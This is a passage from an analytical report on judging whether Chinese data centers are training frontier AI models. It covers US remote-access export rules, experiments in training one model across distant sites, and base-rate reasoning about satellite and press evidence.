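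Data centers that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep renting without a license may "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips but weaker for one that already has all it needs.

Enforcement of the rules will matter as much as their text. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US officials suspect of selling remote access to Chinese customers. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Rhodium Group reports that the department had stalled that step for months.

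Rhodium considers a muddled middle course most likely, in which Washington neither enforces the rule fully nor replaces it with regulated rental through American cloud companies. Strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licenses and a crackdown on smuggling, would widen the gap from sevenfold to twelvefold. If the number of chips in the United States is the same in both scenarios, Chinese companies would lose about 40 percent of the computing power they could otherwise use in 2027. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

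### How the rule could change the baseline

Developers that lose access to chips they rent abroad will want to move some of that work to China, but they can't move all of it soon. Replacing 1 million H100-equivalents with Ascend 950s would take about 2 million chips, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026, and about 3.5 gigawatts of IT power.

A more practical response would be to reserve the Nvidia chips already in China for training and move AI serving onto Huawei's chips, which are more competitive at serving than at training. Some halls in the hubs could then switch from serving to training without any new construction, cooling or power lines, so satellite images from before and after the switch might look the same.

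New buildings would follow later, because Chinese companies usually need 6 to 12 months to build a data center. The campuses already under construction in November 2026 therefore can't be a response to the rule. From about the middle of 2027, an analyst should expect more AI halls in the hubs, and more training in them, even if Chinese developers do no more training in total than before. A new training site in Inner Mongolia would then be less surprising, and it might only replace one in Malaysia. If its tenant gave up a similar amount of rented capacity abroad at about the same time, relocation would be the more likely explanation.

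## Experiments in training one model across distant sites

China's AI chips are spread over many hubs. An analyst would normally count that against a frontier training effort, because developers prefer to train on chips packed close together. Dispersal would matter much less if distant sites could train one model together. Experiments have shown that several sites can share a training run, but the published tests are far smaller than a frontier effort. Joining a few big campuses is also very different from joining hundreds of small centers.

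### What the sites have to exchange

The simplest way to spread training over several sites is to give each one a full copy of the model. Each site processes different text and calculates an update, a small change to every parameter. The sites then average their updates so that the copies stay identical. Ordinary training repeats this exchange at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

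A model with a trillion parameters produces a trillion numbers per step. At 16 bits each, they come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send them depends on the capacity of the link:

- At 400 gigabits a second: 16 trillion ÷ 400 billion = 40 seconds
- At 10 terabits a second: 16 trillion ÷ 10 trillion = 1.6 seconds

Officials say the delay between hubs is now below 20 milliseconds. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would wait for 40 of every 50 seconds on the slower link and 1.6 of every 11.6 seconds on the faster one. A delay of 20 milliseconds is one two-thousandth of the 40-second wait and about 1 percent of the 1.6-second wait. Removing it entirely would barely change either result, so a link's capacity usually matters more than its delay.

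NVIDIA lists delays of 20 milliseconds or more between regions among the main obstacles to training one model across distant sites. Chips that split the arithmetic within a single layer of the model must exchange results in microseconds, so developers keep that work inside one server or building. Delay also makes data loss more disruptive. With a round trip of 40 milliseconds, a 400-gigabit-per-second link has 2 gigabytes in transit before the sender can detect a loss.

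Optical fiber can carry the necessary traffic. Reddy (2026) calculates in *A Link Budget for Learning* that one wavelength of light can carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second over 1,000 kilometers. Twelve such wavelengths would provide about 10 terabits a second, and one fiber can carry dozens.

Price is a bigger obstacle. Hanso reported that a private one-gigabit line costs 160,000 yuan a month. At that rate, 10 terabits would cost 1.6 billion yuan ($235 million) a month. A large company would lease whole fibers for much less, but it would still have to arrange a dedicated route. According to Xiong, China had built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and other key regions by June 2026, but that count doesn't show how much capacity one customer could reserve.

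### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Each site then sends the total change in its parameters:

Site's update = parameters before the local steps − parameters after them

The system averages these updates and applies the result with momentum, carrying over part of the previous change. This works much better than averaging the copies. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, keeps computing during the transfer, and shortens each number to 4 bits.

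The table shows the average capacity each site would need for the trillion-parameter model, if steps take 10 seconds and the chips keep computing while the data travels.

| Exchange | Data sent | Time available | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1,600 gigabits/s |
| Every 24 steps, 16-bit | 2 TB | 240 seconds | 67 gigabits/s |
| Every 24 steps, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 240 seconds | 17 gigabits/s |
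| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 1,000 seconds | 4 gigabits/s |

Even at the retail price, 17 gigabits a second would cost only about $400,000 a month. It is harder to determine whether a model trained this way is as good.

Training one model across distant sites is feasible at moderate scale. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using eight groups of chips that didn't wait for one another. A central program combined whichever updates had arrived. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters.

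Those results don't depend on the groups being far apart, but in a related test Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. A trillion-parameter model is about 83 times as large, so the same schedule would need roughly 170 to 420 gigabits a second, which a large company could obtain.

Other researchers have tried larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow links, and calls its test the largest of its kind at the time. All these models are much smaller than the trillion-parameter systems that leading Chinese developers train. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that DiLoCo-style methods improve as models grow. This evidence makes failure at larger scale less likely, but the methods still need to be tested at that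 scale.

Short experiments can also miss problems. In one of Reddy's simulations, 4-bit updates raised the model's error by 1.8 percent after 40 exchanges and by 86 percent after 640, because the copies drifted apart. A simple correction removed the added error. The simulated model had only 22,000 parameters, so the percentages don't carry over to large models, but a developer would want to see a long run before risking months of computation on 50,000 chips.

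### The Future Network Test Facility

China's best-known claim in this area concerns the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation. It is an experimental network with more than 55,000 kilometers of optical links across 40 cities. It passed its national acceptance review in Nanjing and began formal operation on December 3, 2025.

The original report, Jin's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025) in Science and Technology Daily, states that computing resources pooled across 2,000 kilometers can reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center of the same size. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) omits that figure. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) goes much further than the evidence, as its title suggests.

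The launch demonstration was a file transfer, not a training run. Engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Wuhan in about 1.6 hours. In *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*, Tom's Hardware calculates a speed of about 100 gigabits a second. Jin, however, describes a 50-gigabit channel, on which the transfer should have taken 3.2 hours. The claim that the transfer would take 699 days over the ordinary internet assumes a connection slower than 10 megabits a second.

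The more useful result was that the reserved channel kept its speed when engineers added 50 gigabits a second of competing traffic, while an unreserved one fell from 42 gigabits a second to less than 1. Reliable capacity would help any company that trains across sites. But at 50 gigabits a second, one full set of 16-bit updates for a trillion-parameter model would take more than five minutes to send.

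The 98 percent figure probably comes from tests that Purple Mountain Laboratories and its partners (2025) described in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper published four months before the launch. The tests used a 101-billion-parameter model and 24 Nvidia H20 chips, a weakened design made for China. They compared training at one site with training split between two sites, identified as Qingyang and Hangzhou, over 2,000 kilometers of fiber.

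| Test | Samples per step | Step at one site | Step across two sites | Share of single-site speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| Sending while computing | 30 | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| Larger batch | 128 | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The best result is largely due to the longer step. Splitting the larger batch between sites added 4.4 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds in the second test, but that was a smaller share of a 210-second step. The larger batch is a realistic size, since its roughly 2 million tokens are normal for a large model.

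The test's small size is a more serious limitation. Its 24 chips have a lower combined peak speed than four H100s. At the speed of the best run, they would need more than a century to process the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used for LongCat 2.0. The team measured speed over a number of steps and didn't report a finished model. It also used two sites at a time, not 40 cities.

The team split the model's layers between the two sites instead of using DiLoCo, so only the intermediate results for each token had to cross the link. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so the model should be as good as one trained at a single site. But the traffic grows with the number of tokens processed each second. The 98 percent run handled about 9,800 tokens a second. If each token required sending 4,096 16-bit numbers in each direction, as the model's standard design implies, the traffic averaged about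 0.6 gigabits a second each way.

LongCat's training probably processed about 12 million tokens a second, based on Cunningham's estimate that it took 33 days. With 8,000 numbers per token, the same split would need about 1.6 terabits a second, roughly 2,500 times the rate in the test. The published result therefore supports the basic method but doesn't show that it would work over a link of the size a frontier effort would need.

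Jin also quotes the project's director, Liu Yunjie, as saying that each training step for a model of about 100 billion parameters takes 16 seconds on the network. None of the steps in the white paper was that short, so Liu must have been describing a different test. The newspaper doesn't say how many chips were used.

### Joining a few large campuses

American developers want to link campuses mainly because a single site may not have enough power. Google trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* explains that each large group of chips held a copy of the model. Microsoft describes a network of up to 400 terabits a second between its AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network could share a 10-gigawatt training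 run.

Chinese developers have less need to split training across sites to get enough power, since one large campus could run even 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. They might still link campuses because their chips arrived in several batches or because no landlord had enough space in one place. Two campuses in Inner Mongolia would be much closer together than the sites in the 2,000-kilometer test.

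If a company has two or three large campuses, the distance between them is therefore weak evidence against a frontier training effort. The company could install the same chips and software at each site and lease fiber between them, but it would still need to own or rent enough chips in total. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies have enough computing power for frontier models, even by combining several locations.

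### Pooling hundreds of small centers

Small centers have different owners, chips and working practices. Many also couldn't hold a full copy of a very large model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. That would fill the memory of 200 H100s, leaving no room for the data being processed. A center with 100 petaflops of 16-bit computing power has only about 100 H100s. Several centers could divide one copy among them, but they would then have to exchange data at every training step.

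Different chips can work together if their speeds are similar. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google chip. The slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added some artificial variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the system did useful work 84 percent of the time. Combining the updates that arrived within a short window raised this to 100 percent without a clear loss of quality. When the team removed the window, the average score on image tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

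China's mix of chips is harder to manage, since an H100 has about 2.6 times the peak speed of a Huawei 910B and uses different software. Purple Mountain Laboratories added four cards from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX to its 24 H20s, which raised the training speed by 11 percent. This shows that chips from two makers can train a model together, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work across hundreds of centers.

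Separate owners create problems even when the chips match. All parts of a training job have to start together, and if one center gives its chips to a more urgent customer, the rest must stop. In the team's own test, the scheduling system offered a suitable pair of sites, but another user then took some of the chips in Qingyang, and the job could start only after the system evicted that user.

Purple Mountain Laboratories presents pooling as a service for ordinary companies that want to adapt an existing model, perhaps with a few dozen chips for three days, rather than as a way to train frontier models. It expects developers of the largest models to use no more than three carefully chosen sites and, if possible, to move all the servers into one building. Dispersal among hundreds of small, mixed centers therefore remains good evidence against a frontier effort.

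### A network that routes jobs

The planned national computing network mostly matches each job to a single center, which is simpler than training one model across distant sites. When a customer submits a job, the network finds a center with suitable chips, enough free capacity and an acceptable price, and the whole job can then run there. An official quoted by the People's Government of Hunan Province describes the aim as finding the "most suitable lane" for every task.

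By October 2026, the national platform listed more than 2,000 computing products and was connected to more than 300 large models, according to Xiong. The official plan for linking public computing calls for matching supply and demand across owners, chip designs and regions by the end of 2026. A platform could meet that goal without splitting a training run between two centers. In August 2025, Purple Mountain Laboratories wrote that many so-called scheduling platforms were sales portals or marketplaces, and compared China's AI computing to many small wells instead of one large pool.

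The growth of this network is weak evidence that the hubs can train a frontier model together. New fiber between hubs is only slightly better evidence, because it also carries ordinary cloud traffic. A dedicated link of several terabits a second between two AI campuses with the same tenant would be much stronger evidence, although the tenant might also want it to copy data or move users' requests between sites.

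## Judging a new site from the combined evidence

A fast link between two campuses, rooftop cooling towers and a reported chip order may all be part of one training effort, or they may belong to three unrelated businesses. To combine these clues, an analyst has to estimate how much more often each one appears at one kind of site than at another. The table rates the main kinds of evidence on the analyst's two questions.

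| Evidence | Ordinary cloud or AI? | AI serving or frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Address in a hub | Weak, and weaker each year | None |
| Official rack and petaflop counts | Good for a region, poor for one building | None |
| Press visits and interviews | Good if the reporter saw the equipment | Fair, since staff may mention training but rarely its scale |
| Building inventories | Fair, better with power per rack | Fair, better if one AI developer rents the whole site |
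| Satellite images of cooling | Strong | Almost none |
| Approvals, tenders and announcements | Good if they name the chips | Weak, since they describe plans |
| National chip supply | None for a single building | Limits how many efforts are possible |
| Confirmed chip delivery to one user | Strong | Strong if the chips are numerous and suit training |
| Fast links between sites | Weak | Weak, unless a dedicated link joins two sites with one tenant |

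Most of this evidence helps answer the first question but does little to answer the second, because serving and training use the same chips, power and cooling. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that may be used to experiment on, train or run models, and notes that the buildings at one listed site may not be networked together. Being on its list therefore answers only the first question.

Dense cooling is like a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, uses the temperature example to describe this problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

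Even proof that a site trains models doesn't establish that it is a frontier effort. China Mobile, a state telecom operator, owns about 20,000 AI chips at a single liquid-cooled center near Hohhot, and Xinhua reports that the company trains its own large models, called Jiutian, there. But the chips' total of 6.7 exaflops, if measured in 16-bit arithmetic, equals only about 6,800 H100s, a twelfth of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus.

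### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a hub has 100 large new buildings, of which 70 hold ordinary cloud and storage, 25 serve AI models and 5 train frontier models. An analyst picks one at random and first finds that it has dense cooling, then learns that its only tenant is an AI laboratory that has received one large delivery of chips.

| | Ordinary | AI serving | Frontier training |
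|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings at the start | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Share with dense cooling | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Buildings with dense cooling | 3.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| **Probability after seeing the cooling** | **11%** | **74%** | **15%** |
| Share with that tenant and delivery | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Buildings with both signs | 0.035 | 2.25 | 2.7 |
| **Probability after seeing both** | **1%** | **45%** | **54%** |

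The cooling nearly rules out an ordinary building, and that alone raises the probability of training from 5 to 15 percent. There are still five serving sites for every training site. The tenant and delivery change that ratio because they are six times as common at training sites as at serving sites.

The result also depends heavily on the starting mix. If only 1 of the 100 buildings trained frontier models, while 29 served models and 70 were ordinary, the same two signs would raise the probability of training to just 17 percent.

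People often neglect the starting mix, which statisticians call the base rate. Heuer gives an example from the Vietnam War. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him in an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. He identifies fighters correctly 80 percent of the time. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly report 12 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. His report is therefore right only 41 percent of the time, though most people trust it.

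Five percent is probably too high a starting figure for a real hub, given the supply of chips. Five projects of the size Cunningham estimates for a model like Kimi K3 would need 250,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s, which could exceed Huawei's whole 2026 output of the version suited to training. Older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips add to the supply, but there is demand for them at other hubs too.

One such project could also fill several buildings, since it would need more power than any of Huawei's working AI halls at Horinger has. Five training buildings might therefore belong to only two projects, and an analyst who has found one training building should check its neighbors before picking another building at random.

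### What can break the calculation

The arithmetic assumes that each clue adds new information. If the analyst counts a second article about the same tenant and delivery as separate evidence, the probability of training rises from 54 to 88 percent. A third article would raise it to 98 percent, even though neither article adds any information about the building.

Reports on the Inner Mongolian campuses are easy to mistake for independent confirmation of one another. The accounts of DeepSeek's planned site in The Next Web and several other outlets all go back to Bloomberg. Linford (2026), in *China built an AI campus's first phase*, reports a 120-megawatt first phase at Envision's campus, but took that figure from SemiAnalysis and so does not independently confirm it. An analyst should trace each report to its origin and count the distinct origins.

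A report is also weaker evidence than the fact it describes. Suppose the press reports a single tenant with a large delivery at 80 percent of the sites that have both, and at 20 percent of the sites that don't. Such a report would raise the probability of training from 15 percent to only 28 percent. A false-report rate of 20 percent doesn't seem too pessimistic for secretive companies and smuggled chips.

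The starting mix of sites changes over time. Hanso counts 633 large and very large data centers in China in 2023, and 60 intelligent computing centers. According to Xinhua, more than 500 intelligent computing centers were operating by June 2026, and the country's AI computing power had grown 177 percent in a year. Suppose the invented hub changes in the same direction, to 30 ordinary buildings, 65 serving sites and the same 5 training sites. A site with dense cooling and a single AI tenant then has a 32 percent probability of being a training site, down from 54 percent, because many more serving sites now show the same signs.

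The size of a frontier effort also changes. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the leader had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger campus has about that many today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, nearly all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China can use at home and abroad. An analyst who waits for a Chinese site of that size will probably find none and miss smaller projects that still produce models close to the best.

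Choosing between a national and a local baseline is harder. Local figures are better for the first question because the hubs differ so much. Xinhua reports that AI makes up more than 96 percent of Hohhot's computing power, though AI's share of the buildings must be lower because ordinary servers take up more space for the same computing power.

For the second question, no hub has enough confirmed training sites to give a local rate, and official descriptions of Inner Mongolia don't give a ratio of serving to training. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the region's computing capacity goes to Beijing and links this to uses that need a quick reply, which suggests serving. A commentary in Inner Mongolia News says the region's business is mainly renting out basic computing power and training models. Both could be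 right, since a Beijing company can rent chips in Ulanqab for either purpose. The sensible compromise is to take the share of AI buildings from the hub and the number of possible training efforts from the national chip supply.

The example also assumes that the analyst picked the building at random, but in practice people study sites that are already in the news. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and says it may never hear of obscure sites. The two Inner Mongolian campuses it has studied closely have only about 8 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and found just two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's at Horinger. One is VNET's in Ulanqab, and the other is Huawei's in Wuhu, a cluster in the Yangtze River Delta that someone watching only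 the west would miss. An analyst can reduce this bias by drawing buildings at random from an inventory and examining each as closely as the famous ones.

### Inner Mongolia's official total and the satellite estimates

Officials and satellite analysts have measured computing capacity in Inner Mongolia in different ways, which offers a rare chance to check their figures against each other. Li and Yuan give the region's official AI capacity as 326,000 petaflops, out of 2.45 million nationally. Epoch AI's estimates for the Huawei and VNET campuses there add up to 204,000 H100-equivalents. How the two figures compare depends on the number format used for the official total.

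| Format assumed | Official total in H100s | The two campuses' share |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 165,000 | 124% |
| 16-bit | 329,000 | 62% |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 4.9 million | 4% |

The 16-bit reading fits best, because the 8-bit reading would mean that two campuses had more computing power than the whole region. The region's electricity use also supports the 16-bit reading. The official and satellite figures therefore agree on the scale of the region's AI buildout.

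They agree less well on where the chips are. A 62 percent share is high for two campuses in a region where the Horinger area alone has 62 computing centers, according to Inner Mongolia News. The problem is mostly in Ulanqab, where the estimate for VNET's campus is hard to reconcile with the city's own figures and is best read as what the halls could hold. If the halls were 76 percent full, the rate Epoch AI uses at Horinger, the two campuses' share would fall to 53 percent.

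Company announcements differ from the official total by much more. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that Envision announced the completion of its Ulanqab campus on August 6. Envision advertises a million petaflops there, three times the official AI total for the whole region, yet Ulanqab's own count showed no such increase. In this case the official count is the better measure of installed capacity, and the announced figure reflects what Envision hopes to rent out.

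### False alarms and missed warnings

An analyst can mistake subsidized construction for a crash program, or dismiss a real one because its building looks ordinary or stands in a well-known hub. Two nuclear cases illustrate these risks. In 1998 American officials suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, was meant for nuclear weapons work. Inspectors who visited in May 1999 found unfinished, empty tunnels. In Syria, analysts nearly made the opposite mistake. US officials said in 2008 that analysts had spotted a puzzling building near the Euphrates in satellite images but could not confirm it was a nuclear reactor until they obtained photographs from inside. The builders had covered the reactor with plain walls and a false roof.

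Plans by state companies in the hubs are a likely source of false alarms because they can sound like national training projects. According to Inner Mongolia News, state-owned China Telecom intends to build a "GW-class" computing hub across its parks in Horinger and Ulanqab. The company plans to spend a little over 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) on computing by 2030. At Epoch AI's $38 million a megawatt, that would pay for about 40 megawatts of equipped AI halls. At ChinaTalk's estimate for buildings alone, it would pay for about 245 megawatts. Either the company expects customers to bring most of the equipment, or it won't reach a gigawatt until well after 2030.

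Many uses of the hubs' AI chips are also modest. Hanso's examples include a system that monitors hygiene at rice-noodle stalls in Changsha and a DeepSeek model that helps the Qingyang government deliver public services.

An analyst could have missed the training run for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, because few people looking for a very large run would have started with a food delivery company. A model closer to the frontier could come from a site only a few times as big as the one used for LongCat 2.0. The near-identical buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus also show that an ordinary shell is no reason to dismiss a hall.

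Reducing one error increases the other. The next table applies two rules to 1,000 buildings with the example's original mix, in which 50 buildings train frontier models.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Buildings flagged | Training sites found | False alarms | Training sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cooling | 305 | 45 | 260 | 5 |
| Dense cooling, one AI tenant and a large delivery | 50 | 27 | 23 | 23 |

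The loose rule finds nearly every training site, but six out of seven sites it flags are not training sites. Slightly more than half of the sites flagged by the strict rule are training sites, but it misses almost half of all training sites. Richard Betts argued more generally in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that more sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, which make officials less responsive to warnings.

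An analyst can ease this problem by using each rule for a different decision. A recent high-resolution satellite image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so dense cooling alone is enough reason to buy one. Telling a government that China has begun a crash program could change export rules or provoke a response, so that claim should at least meet the strict rule, with evidence from independent sources and an estimate of how many chips the site holds.

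### Changes that should prompt a second look

Heuer advises analysts to write down in advance what they would expect to see if their judgment were wrong. This guards against explaining away each new fact as it arrives. For a site in a hub that an analyst has judged to be ordinary or to serve AI models, the following changes would justify another look:

- **New cooling on a finished hall.** Extra units on a building that had few, such as those in Huawei's North zone, would suggest that the owner is bringing in AI chips.
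- **A new substation without new halls.** The existing buildings may be about to draw much more power. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred about 150 megawatts for a new substation from the size of its neighbor, which matched what the local utility had announced.
- **One AI developer replacing many tenants.** This matters most if the developer takes neighboring halls from several landlords, since no single lease would show the full size of the site.
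- **A large delivery of chips suited to training.** Tens of thousands of Ascend 950DTs for one user would be more telling than the same number of 950PRs. Nvidia chips raise the probability somewhat, because Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But the same chips are also excellent for serving.
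- **A dedicated link of several terabits a second to another site with the same tenant.** The two sites may be sharing a training run, so the analyst should add their chips together.
- **Steady heat or power use, day and night, for weeks.** At a site that used to follow its users' waking hours, this could mean a switch to training.

The first two changes mainly help show whether a site holds AI chips, and the other four mainly help show what the chips are doing. Two or three of those four at one site, reported by independent sources, would be much stronger evidence than another gigawatt announcement.

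Some changes, including delays, should lower an analyst's estimate. A tenant that starts renting its chips by the hour to many customers is probably not keeping them for one long training run. A developer that fills a hall in Ulanqab while giving up a similar amount of capacity in Malaysia may only be moving work back to China. Epoch AI expects Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus to open in late December. If the building's fans are still not turning in the spring, the most likely explanation is a shortage of chips or customers.
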